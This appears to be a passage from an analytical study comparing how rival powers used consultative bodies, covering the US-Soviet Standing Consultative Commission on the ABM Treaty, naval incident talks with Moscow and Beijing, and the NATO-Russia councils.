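In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed that the radar of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, the SA-5, seemed to be tracking long-range missiles during flight tests. The Soviets might have been using the radar only for measurements, or they might have been starting to turn the SA-5 into a missile defense. According to a State Department report printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, such a conversion would have required many more tests and visible changes to the rest of the system.

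Washington waited to raise the question until officials were sure of their facts, then asked for a special session in early 1975. The Soviets agreed to meet and answered that they had tested no air-defense radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit radars used for measurement or for safety at a test range. The Americans had said much the same in their own statement of April 1972, which Graybeal later admitted may have hurt their case. The tracking stopped shortly after the exchange.

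The Soviets conceded nothing, and they may simply have finished their tests. The agreements they signed later are better evidence that the talks had an effect. In November 1978 the two commissioners signed the commission's *Agreed Statement*, which defined testing "in an ABM mode". A radar would count as tested in this mode, for example, if it tracked a long-range missile and guided an interceptor toward it. The two sides also promised not to use air-defense radars at test ranges to take measurements on long-range missiles, which ended the exemption that Moscow had relied on. The commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) went further and barred both sides from launching long-range missiles toward a test range, or interceptors from it, while air-defense equipment there was operating. If an unidentified aircraft forced one side to break this rule, that side would explain the event within 30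 days.

The Americans faced a similar complaint about shelters over their Minuteman missile silos. Crews had long used small shelters to keep out the weather, but in 1973 they began to use prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for 10 days to 4 weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment. The Americans replied that the shelters were only protection from the weather, but in 1977 they reduced the shelters' size by almost half. The Soviets said that the shelters still blocked their view. The Americans insisted that they had done enough, then stopped using the shelters altogether in May 1979 as part of the negotiations on a second arms agreement, SALT II.

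In both disputes, the accused government denied wrongdoing but stopped the disputed activity. Stopping is easier in private, where it does not look like a confession. Another complaint, about new Soviet silos, turned out to be groundless. The silos would have violated the interim agreement if they were meant for missiles, but the Soviets said they were launch-control centers. Later intelligence supported this, and Washington closed the matter in 1977.

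Some of the talk was scorekeeping. Buchheim said the Soviets insisted on discussing about as many American activities as Soviet ones. They asked, for instance, about 177 obsolete American missile launchers, some of which the U.S. government had sold. Graybeal thought the shelters were the Soviets' only genuine complaint.

### Taking missiles apart

The commission spent only a small fraction of its time on complaints and most of it on the details of carrying out the agreements. Under the interim agreement, the Soviets could put more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if they retired older launchers in exchange, so the commission had to define "retired". Its procedures, which the two foreign ministers signed in July 1974, required the Soviets to put an old launcher in a state where restoring it would take longer than building a new one. They had four months to finish, starting when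 the replacement submarine left for sea trials. Graybeal estimated that the Americans obtained about 80% of the detailed requirements they had first proposed. A 1976 supplement covered the replacement of missile defenses, and a further *Agreed Statement* gave each side a year to dismantle the radars it was replacing.

In early 1976 the Soviets missed the deadline on 41 launchers, and they acknowledged this while the Americans were preparing to complain. They promised to finish by June 1 and to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until then. Howard Stoertz, a senior American intelligence officer, thought only the highest Soviet leaders could have authorized such an admission. The State Department reported that the Soviets kept both promises, although the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the work was not finished until October.

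The Soviets probably expected to be found out, which gave them a reason to speak first. American officials could compare what the Soviets told them in Geneva with satellite pictures.

Buchheim told the Senate committee that every Soviet practice the United States had questioned had stopped or turned out to be harmless. His account warrants some caution, since the Carter administration was trying to win the Senate's consent to SALT II. The commission had also failed to settle a dispute over the SS-19, a Soviet missile much larger than the one it replaced. The Soviets had refused a size limit in 1972, so the Americans had announced one unilaterally, and the Soviets ignored it. The two sides passed the problem to the SALT II negotiators, who agreed on a definition. Graybeal approved of the transfer, because a government that negotiates the same point in two places may have to make concessions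 for it twice.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American intelligence detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was about 500 miles inland, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, and almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The treaty did not allow an early-warning radar there. According to a leaked government document reported in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, General Richard Ellis, by then the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

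They held to that answer for years. On December 24, 1986, Vitaly Katayev, an official on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar did contradict the treaty, because it faced inward to cover a gap in the northeast. He added that the Americans had heard many explanations about space and disputed them. George Washington University has published the note. Six days before the note, a British minister had told the House of Lords that Washington still had no satisfactory reply, according to Hansard (1986).

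Moscow also made a countercharge about American radars in Greenland and England. It halted construction at Krasnoyarsk in October 1987. The following July it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* quotes Viktor Karpov, who announced the offer but still denied any violation. Karpov had been the first Soviet deputy commissioner.

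By then Washington had stopped looking for a compromise. It instructed its delegation to the treaty's five-year review in August 1988 to press for the radar's removal and put the American position on record, but not to negotiate, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. The commission had issued a joint communiqué at each of the 1977 and 1982 reviews. The 1988 review ended with two separate statements, according to the list in FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts*. In September 1989 the Soviets dropped their conditions, and in October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been a violation. The admission came outside the commission, from a new leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev that wanted a broader arms agreement.

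### Did the commission bury violations?

Reagan administration officials thought the commission's privacy had protected Soviet cheating. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger compared the commission to the memory hole in George Orwell's *1984*, into which clerks drop inconvenient records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, his assistant secretary Richard Perle said it was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" when the real problem was violations. Many in the administration wanted to scrap the commission.

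The two commissioners had defended the privacy rule in 1979. Buchheim said that the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but resented it in public. Graybeal argued that privacy gave both sides time to clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders declared the treaty broken. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out, however, that the public would believe a specific charge over a general assurance that officials had dealt with everything. Six congressional committees received a record of what the commission agreed, but not the minutes.

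Perle was right that Krasnoyarsk was not ambiguous. The Soviets had a chance to answer in private, and at least one of their own officials knew that their answer was wrong. Complying was also much more expensive than in the SA-5 dispute, which the Soviets could end by switching off a radar. At Krasnoyarsk they had to abandon two ten-story buildings. Stronger powers would hardly have helped the commission, since it could not have ruled against the Soviets without a Soviet vote.

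The charge of burying violations fits this case less well. Ellis confronted the Soviets about the breach, and the administration publicized it while the commission continued to meet, although the complaint remained unresolved.

Some observers blamed the administration for the commission's decline. Everard's thesis *Arms Control Discourse* finds that Washington played down the commission's role from 1981 to 1985, and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. A 1986 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, said that opponents of arms control had essentially destroyed the commission. That was an exaggeration, because the commission kept meeting twice a year through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the worst years of the early 1980s. Its sixteenth session opened in August 1979, and *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, an American planning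 paper, shows officials preparing for the twenty-ninth in October 1985. The commission also produced the new rule on air-defense radars in June 1985, during the Krasnoyarsk dispute, though it may not deserve all the credit, since the superpowers had resumed their main arms talks that March.

### A new task in the 1990s

After the Soviet Union broke up, the commission had to decide which of the new states would inherit the treaty. From late 1993 it also tried to settle the harder question of which missile defenses the treaty limited. The United States wanted defenses against shorter-range missiles, like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty did not limit such defenses as long as they could not counter long-range missiles, but it did not define the boundary between the two.

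This took almost four years and required help from higher levels of government, including a joint statement by Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin in March 1997. That September, representatives of the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements, according to the Acronym Institute. The statements barred testing both slower and faster interceptors against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometers a second or farther than 3,500 kilometers. Interceptors with speeds up to 3 kilometers a second were lawful if they met this condition, but each government would still have to judge for itself whether faster ones complied. According to the text published by NTI, the five states also agreed to exchange information about their plans every year and to take any concerns to the commission.

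None of this entered into force, because President Clinton never submitted the documents to the Senate. The Senate had insisted in May 1997 on voting on the agreement that made the other former Soviet republics parties to the treaty. Many Republicans, who held the majority, wanted a national missile defense and did not want to save a treaty that forbade one. In April 2000 the Russian parliament made START II, a separate nuclear treaty, depend on American ratification of the documents, so START II failed too. President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The withdrawal also ended the commission.

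Domestic politics is the more direct explanation, because the negotiators finished their work and the agreements then failed in Washington. But the new agenda gave domestic opponents an opportunity to block the agreements. The dismantling procedures of the 1970s had created no new limits, so the administration had sent them to Congress only for information. Once the commission was deciding which weapons a country could build, senators had a much stronger claim to a vote. The commission's membership changed at the same time as its agenda, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. There is also little sign that the new task made the two sides distrust each other more, since Russia wanted the agreements ratified.

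### The commission under New START

The United States and Russia set up a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, under the New START treaty of 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The commission also met in private, normally twice a year, and neither side could outvote the other. It had more evidence than its predecessor because inspectors could check what the delegates said. It still left some disputes unresolved, including Russia's complaint, made from 2018, that the United States could reverse the changes it had made to submarine launch tubes and bombers to remove them from the count.

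The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors from its bases. The commission was due to meet in Cairo on November 29 to discuss resuming inspections, but Russia called off the session the day before. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that the Americans wanted to talk only about inspections and ignored Russia's priorities. He also acknowledged that the war had affected the decision.

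The New START commission last met in October 2021. In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to convene the commission. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western help for Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The commission's rules were much like those of the Standing Consultative Commission, which kept meeting through the Soviet war in Afghanistan, so its design does not explain why it stopped meeting.

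## Naval talks between Washington and Moscow, and between Washington and Beijing

American and Soviet naval officers began meeting yearly in 1973 to deal with ships that were already running into each other, whereas the Standing Consultative Commission dealt with weapons that neither government ever used in war. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 provided for the naval meetings and set rules for how the two fleets should behave around each other. In 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for similar meetings but contained no rules of conduct. The American and Soviet officers kept meeting through some of the tensest years of the Cold War, but the Americans and Chinese have missed meetings because of a dispute over the agenda and a politician's visit to Taiwan.

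### Playing chicken at sea

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began to operate far from home and to harass American carriers while they launched aircraft or took on supplies. Its crews aimed weapons, fired flares and blinded the Americans with searchlights. American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later led the U.S. Navy, had played chicken with a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962, and he admitted that both sides took part. The historian David Winkler described these years in a talk printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

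On May 10, 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan, and a second Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker* the next day. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that the government consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases. In April 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed talks instead. Moscow ignored the offer even after a Soviet bomber crashed while flying past an American carrier that May. It finally accepted in November 1970.

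Winkler considers several reasons for the change of mind. A Soviet captain told one of the American negotiators that the fleet had grown very fast, that men in their early thirties now commanded its missile ships, and that some might not be mature enough for the job. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown and was easy to harass. The Soviet Navy, long the junior service, would also gain prestige as the only Soviet service with its own relationship with an American counterpart.

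The two naval staffs negotiated the agreement in only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to practical talks that drew little political attention. The one serious disagreement was over fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Soviets wanted them, but the Americans refused because they would have hindered American intelligence-gathering and might have set a precedent in the law of the sea negotiations then under way. The Soviets signed anyway and kept attending later meetings, where they raised the idea again without success.

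The rules concern seamanship. A ship must stay far enough from the other side's ships to avoid collision, and must not get in the way of a formation or a carrier launching aircraft. It may keep watching the other side's ships but may not endanger or "embarrass" them, which in naval usage means hamper their movements. The agreement also forbids mock attacks, launching objects toward passing ships, shining lights at their bridges and performing aerobatics above them. It does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in a summary. Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

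### From the ship to the conference table

The rules were binding, but the yearly review was purely consultative, since neither delegation could overrule or punish the other. An American captain who thought a Soviet ship had broken a rule reported it to his navy. The navy protested through the naval attaché, the officer who represents his service at an embassy. If that did not settle the matter, the two delegations took it up at the next review. Washington and Moscow took turns hosting the reviews.

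The first review took place in Washington in May 1973. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Vice Admiral John Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Weinel never understood why he said this, but Alekseyev took it as candor and told people all week how honest Weinel was, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). Weinel had ordered his delegation not to boast or try to learn secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right. The meeting produced a protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships.

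The procedure came under strain in April 1980, when the *Harlan County*, an American landing ship, was watching a Soviet anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days and protested to the attaché in Washington, and two more incidents followed. The next review was due in Moscow on May 12, less than five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Defense Department officials had already considered postponing it or moving it to Vienna, and now the head of the Navy was considering a delay too. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, dissuaded them, arguing that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary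 IncSea Celebrations*.

The Americans showed their displeasure by cutting back on entertainment. They declined the usual excursions outside Moscow. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the Americans took them to a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs. The Soviet officers were hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, but the talks themselves stayed cordial.

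A harder test came in September 1983, when Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese operation to recover a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down near Sakhalin. The United States protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped. According to Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, the Soviets discussed their conduct openly at the 1984 review and did everything they could to restore confidence. The review did nothing about the shooting, which was outside the navies' control.

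The Soviets complained too. Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters in 1983 that they had objected to how American fighters closed in on Soviet bombers, and that the Americans had changed their procedures. A forum is more believable when both sides sometimes give way than when only the accused party changes. Lehman also had little reason to flatter Moscow, since he was enlarging the American fleet to compete with it.

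### Did incidents become rarer?

Incidents are usually said to have fallen from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo gives this figure in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, but does not say who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. The definition clearly matters, since Winkler's book on the subject, which covers seven decades, lists only about 250 adversarial encounters, according to Bogart in *Incidents at Sea*. At 100 a year, the two navies would have reached that total in two and a half years.

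Even if the count is right, the agreement may not explain the whole decline. Incidents had also dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, with no agreement in force, and they rose again in 1970 when the Soviets held a worldwide exercise with more than 200 ships. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, attribute the earlier drop partly to American statements of concern. A count that starts near a peak will usually show some decline, and relations between the superpowers were also improving in 1972.

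Other evidence supports the count. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In 1985 Lehman said that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. A reduction therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain. However, the Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argued in a talk at the Wilson Center that the agreement only changed the form of the confrontation and did not ease the tension. The *Harlan County* affair partly supports his view, because the two navies kept shadowing each other. But the rules were meant only to make shadowing safer, which had some value if the earlier form of confrontation could have started a war.

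### Talks without rules

The American and Chinese defense ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on January 19, 1998. The text, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, provides for a yearly meeting, working groups of specialists, and special meetings when both sides want them. The delegations include foreign ministry staff as well as sailors. The agreement places no requirements on captains or pilots. It lists search and rescue and avoiding accidents among the possible subjects for discussion, but the two sides settle the agenda by consensus.

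The United States and China disagree about what international law allows in an exclusive economic zone, where the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state special rights over fish, oil and other resources. The zone ordinarily extends 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign militaries may gather intelligence there, as they may on the high seas. China considers such surveillance a hostile act that it is entitled to restrict.

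On April 1, 2001, a Chinese J-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its crew for 11 days. Washington said the flight was lawful and the interception unsafe, while Beijing said the flight itself threatened China's security.

Redden and Saunders write that the collision interrupted military contacts for more than a year, but the maritime talks were at least a partial exception. The two sides held a special meeting in Guam that September, a working group meeting in Beijing in December and an annual meeting in Shanghai the following April. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) called the Shanghai meeting the third annual meeting, although the agreement was by then more than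 four years old.

Chinese pilots flew more carefully after 2001, according to Pedrozo, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 1998 negotiations and strongly favors the American position. The talks may have contributed, but the pilot's death may have too. Meanwhile, civilian agencies took over the harassment at sea from the Chinese navy. On March 8, 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship that was towing underwater listening equipment south of Hainan. One was a navy ship, two belonged to the fisheries and oceanographic agencies, and two were commercial ships. The commercial ships tried to snag the towed cable, then stopped in front of the *Impeccable* and forced it to make an emergency halt. Two months later, Chinese fishing boats came within 90 feet of another surveillance ship, the *Victorious*, whose crew drove them off with a fire hose.

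Pedrozo concludes that an agreement between the two navies would not have prevented either incident, because the ships involved were not naval. He adds that the Chinese navy was present at the *Impeccable* incident and that the civilian crews were clearly acting for the government. If so, the problem was more that Beijing wanted the boats there than that its navy could not control them.

### The fight over the agenda

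In the talks, the Americans wanted to work out how ships and aircraft could pass each other safely, while the Chinese wanted to discuss whether the Americans should be there at all. Pedrozo accuses China of trying to hijack the agenda with objections to American surveillance and to arms sales to Taiwan. From Beijing's point of view, the legality of surveillance is the main safety issue, since aircraft that stay away from China's coast will not collide with Chinese fighters. Each side would also concede something by discussing the other's preferred subject, because discussing safe interceptions implies that the flights will continue, and discussing their legality implies that they might have to stop.

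The Soviet talks had begun with a similar disagreement, over fixed distances, but the two navies could set it aside because they had written rules to review. Each year they discussed whether either side had broken the rules and what should change. The Chinese and American delegations had to agree on an agenda first, so either could hold up the whole meeting by refusing the other's list of subjects.

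In December 2020, the Chinese delegation did not appear for naval talks that the Americans had scheduled. Washington said this showed that China did not honor its agreements. China's navy replied that the two sides had not settled the agenda and that the Americans had tried to push China into a meeting on American terms.

By then the two countries had a set of Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters, which their defense ministries agreed on in 2014, sixteen years after the talks were set up. The rules did not end dangerous encounters. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* lists some involving American Poseidon patrol aircraft in 2015 and 2018, though the list cannot show whether there would have been more without the rules. Having rules to review did not guarantee a meeting either, as the failure of 2020 shows.

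The two sides met in December 2021. The next interruption came in August 2022, when China suspended the talks over an issue unrelated to conduct at sea, a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives. The talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) Working Group* (2024). UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the two militaries have met twice a year since.

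The newer meetings seem closer to the Soviet model. In November 2025 the officers reviewed "typical cases" of encounters between their forces, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. In November 2026 they met in Shanghai, the same week that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They discussed how the 2014 rules had worked that year and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Settling the agenda months ahead removes one reason for a meeting to collapse, at least while relations are good.

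Each side's public statements still reflect the old disagreement. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) presented the April 2025 talks as a way to reduce unsafe actions by Chinese forces. A year later, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) referred more neutrally to unsafe "encounters". In Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026), the Chinese navy's account of the same meeting praised communication between the two forces but condemned "close-in reconnaissance" of China.

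### Design or interests

The design of the talks may explain their different records. The Soviet and American delegations were professional sailors with a narrow agenda and a list of rules, so they could discuss a maneuver without discussing Afghanistan. The rules also made the meetings harder to cancel. Cifrino's argument in 1980 worked because the Americans stood to lose an agreement. China gave up much less when it suspended its talks with the United States in 2022, because those talks had no rules from the start and could be held only when both sides agreed on what to say.

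The other explanation is that the Soviet Union shared the United States' interest in mutual restraint, while China does not. By 1972 Soviet ships were spying off both American coasts, so each navy was exposed to the same kind of harassment it inflicted. Both governments also feared that a collision between nuclear-armed fleets could escalate. As in a stag hunt, each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In 2012 China was only just putting its first aircraft carrier into service and had little ability to watch the American coast, so it gained little from a rule that protected surveillance. It also had a reason to harass American ships regardless of how they behaved.

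Redden and Saunders favor this second explanation. They argue that the two countries already had enough rules, including the international regulations on preventing collisions, and that China sometimes broke them on purpose. The danger was useful to Beijing because it might persuade the Americans to stay away. Appeals to the safety of sailors and pilots are unlikely to work on a government that uses the danger to them as pressure. Domestic politics also differed, in that the Soviet Navy gained standing at home by dealing with the Americans as equals, while China's navy gains it by confronting them.

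Two comparisons support their view. In each, the navies are the same and only the subject of the dispute changes. In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Caron* and *Yorktown* in waters that Moscow claimed off Crimea. The American ships were there to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass. Nearly fifteen years of successful naval reviews did not prevent the collisions, because the agreement covered only the high seas and the dispute was about access. The dispute ended in 1989, when Moscow accepted the American reading of the law in a separate statement. The Chinese and American navies, by contrast, worked together professionally against pirates in the Gulf of Aden, far from the waters they disagree about.

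The design of the talks still had some effect. It helped keep the 1980 review on schedule when senior American officials wanted to delay it, and it gave the Soviet Navy a way to stop harassing the recovery ships in 1983 without publicly backing down. But the two sides' interests mattered more, because they determined which rules both could accept. Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China partly because he expected Beijing to demand the fixed distances that Moscow had given up.

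In 2012 Redden and Saunders thought that China might change its view of surveillance off its coast within 10 to 15 years, as its navy grew and began to operate farther from home. Most of that time has passed. The Chinese navy is much larger and the talks are regular again, but Beijing has not accepted this surveillance the way Moscow accepted the passage of foreign warships in 1989.

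## NATO and Russia: a council for consultation and a council that could decide

In 2002, NATO and Russia replaced the council where they had met for five years with a new one. The members stayed almost the same, whereas the two sets of naval talks involved different rivals of the United States. Both councils could make joint decisions, although people often describe the old one as purely consultative. The new council also had no say over the decisions that Russia minded most. The change is therefore a weaker test of how the power to decide affects parties that distrust each other than the usual description suggests.

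### The first council

In the mid-1990s NATO began preparing to admit former Soviet allies. Russia objected, and NATO offered it a formal relationship, mainly to limit the damage. NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, and the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, negotiated the NATO-Russia Founding Act, which NATO and Russian leaders signed in Paris on May 27, 1997. In it, NATO's members said that they had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in the new member countries and that, in the security conditions of the time, they would rely on reinforcements rather than permanently station additional "substantial combat forces". The Polish Institute of International Affairs notes that the Act was a political commitment, not a treaty, and that the two sides never formally agreed on what "substantial combat forces" meant.

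The Act also created the Permanent Joint Council. Ambassadors would meet monthly, and foreign and defense ministers twice a year. The two sides would set the agenda together from a list of about 20 subjects, including peacekeeping, nuclear safety, missile defense and drug trafficking, and could add others if both agreed. The council could not discuss the internal affairs of NATO, its members or Russia. In a crisis, the two sides would consult mainly through the council.

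Neither side received a veto over the other's actions. The *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* (1997), as published by the Arms Control Association, provides for joint decisions as well as consultation. The two sides could make these decisions "to the maximum extent possible, where appropriate", once they had reached consensus. A draft in the National Security Archive's collection lists only consultation, cooperation and joint action, so the negotiators seem to have added joint decisions on purpose.

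President Bill Clinton told Americans that Russia would have a voice but not a veto, while President Boris Yeltsin told Russians that a decision would not go through if Russia opposed it. Yeltsin's description was true of the council's joint decisions but not of NATO's own, which were the ones his listeners cared about.

In practice, NATO's members agreed on a common position before they met Russia, a format diplomats called "19+1" once NATO had 19 members. The Russian ambassador therefore had little influence, because any ally he persuaded would have had to reopen a compromise with all the others. Both sides could still learn from the meetings, but there was little of the free conversation that made talk effective in the laboratory.

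### Kosovo and the walkout

On March 24, 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its repression of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Russia had opposed the use of force, and NATO acted without authorization from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined the alliance less than two weeks earlier. Primakov, by then prime minister, was flying to Washington when he learned the bombing was about to start, and he turned his plane around over the Atlantic. Moscow withdrew its liaison officers from NATO headquarters and stopped attending the council, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

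According to Hansard (1999), the council met again on July 23, six weeks after the bombing ended. At Russia's insistence, the members discussed only the peacekeeping mission in Kosovo, where Russian troops were serving alongside NATO's. The agenda widened again after NATO's new secretary general, George Robertson, visited Moscow in February 2000. Russian generals had tried to block the visit and wanted to keep the talks limited to Kosovo. Robertson said afterwards that Vladimir Putin, then acting president, had made it clear that he himself had decided to resume relations. The Jamestown Foundation's *NATO-RUSSIAN COUNCIL MEETING IN BRUSSELS* dates the return to regular meetings to March 15.

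The council's rules did not change during that year. Russia left because NATO had gone to war despite its objections, and it came back because a new president wanted better relations. The members then discussed more subjects. According to NATO, their program for 2001 followed discussions of military doctrine, arms control, retraining for discharged soldiers, and search and rescue at sea. Search and rescue had become urgent in August 2000, when the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank with all 118 of its crew.

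### Twenty at the table

According to NATO (2002), the attacks of September 11, 2001, prompted the creation of the NATO-Russia Council. Putin supported the American campaign against terrorism, and in November British Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to him and to NATO's leaders to propose closer ties. On May 28, 2002, Putin and the 19 NATO leaders signed the Rome Declaration, which replaced the Permanent Joint Council with the new council.

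| | Permanent Joint Council, 1997 | NATO-Russia Council, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | NATO as a bloc, and Russia | Each NATO country and Russia, as equals |
| Chair | NATO's secretary general, one allied representative and one Russian | NATO's secretary general |
| Joint decisions | Case by case, after consensus | By consensus, with all members responsible for carrying them out |
| Subjects | About 20, and others if both sides agree | The same list, with nine fields for early work |
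| Preparation | Working groups if needed | A committee that meets twice a month, and working groups |
| Emergency meetings | Possible | At the request of any member |

The new rules gave Russia no power over NATO's own decisions, which the alliance continued to make in a council where Russia had no seat. Russia also gave up its share of the chairmanship. The Rome Declaration reaffirmed the commitments of the Founding Act, including the rule against vetoes, and any NATO member could still ask to take a subject back to the alliance.

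Russia gained a different way of working with the allies. Allied delegates now spoke for their own countries, so a Russian diplomat could seek support from Germany or Italy before the allies had agreed on a common position. The preparatory committee gave officials a reason to meet every two weeks. Robertson said the two councils differed in chemistry rather than arithmetic, which was a fair summary of the rules. Some people at the time thought the change was bigger than that. *NATO, Russia upgrade ties at Italy summit* (MacPherson, 2002) reported that Russia would have an equal voice in decisions on terrorism, arms control and crisis management.

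### What the council produced

The council set up more than 25 working groups and committees, according to Kommersant's *Как создавался и работал Совет Россия—НАТО*. Many exchanged views, but some ran projects with budgets, staff and results that outsiders could count.

Counter-narcotics training reached more people than any other project. It began in December 2005, and by 2014 it had trained roughly 4,000 officers from Afghanistan, Central Asia and Pakistan. Afghan heroin was killing Russians and NATO had troops in Afghanistan, so both sides wanted better border guards and police, and the training required little trust between them.

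Work on submarine rescue involved more sensitive equipment. Russian and NATO rescue crews practiced together in the Mediterranean in June 2005. That August, a British underwater vehicle cut free a small Russian submarine tangled in cables off Kamchatka, and all seven men aboard survived. Britain sent the vehicle on its own, so the council was not responsible for the rescue, but the Russians asked for foreign help far sooner than they had for the *Kursk*. In 2011, a Russian submarine took part in a NATO rescue exercise for the first time, off Spain.

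The members also built a system for sharing information about aircraft near their borders, with coordination centers in Moscow and Warsaw. If an airliner stopped answering its radio, controllers on both sides could see it and work out whether terrorists had seized it. The system began operating in December 2011, more than nine years after the leaders agreed to work together on airspace. In a separate project, the members developed a device for detecting explosives in crowds and tested it in a subway station in 2013.

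The helicopter fund began in 2011, less than three years after the war in Georgia, when relations were still recovering. It helped the Afghan air force maintain its Russian-built aircraft. It paid for spare parts and had trained about 40 Afghan maintenance workers by the end of 2013. That is a small number, but Afghan crews already knew these helicopters, and Russia had the expertise to maintain them.

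### What it could not settle

Missile defense was on the agendas of both councils, and the members at first made progress on it. Between 2004 and 2008 they held several exercises to test whether their defenses against short-range missiles could work together. These defenses protect soldiers in the field and do not threaten Russia's long-range missiles.

In 2010, NATO decided to defend all of its European members' territory against missiles. President Dmitry Medvedev proposed that Russia and NATO each take responsibility for shooting down missiles over its own sector. NATO refused to depend on a non-member for its defense and proposed two separate systems that would exchange data. Russia then asked for a legal guarantee that NATO would not aim its interceptors at Russian missiles, and NATO declined. The consensus rule made no difference, because each side could carry out its own plan without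 a joint decision. NATO continued to build its system while the talks made no progress.

The members did no better with conventional forces. In Rome they had promised to work toward ratifying an updated version of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. NATO's members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its remaining troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia denied that the two matters were connected, and in December 2007 it suspended its participation in the treaty. Work on the treaty was one of the council's listed tasks, so a narrow mandate does not explain the failure.

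The NATO-Russia Council had no power to decide on NATO's enlargement. Seven countries joined the alliance in 2004, including the former Soviet republics of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In April 2008, NATO's leaders declared in Bucharest that Ukraine and Georgia would become members one day. Putin met the same leaders at a summit of the council the next day, when he could only comment on a decision they had already made.

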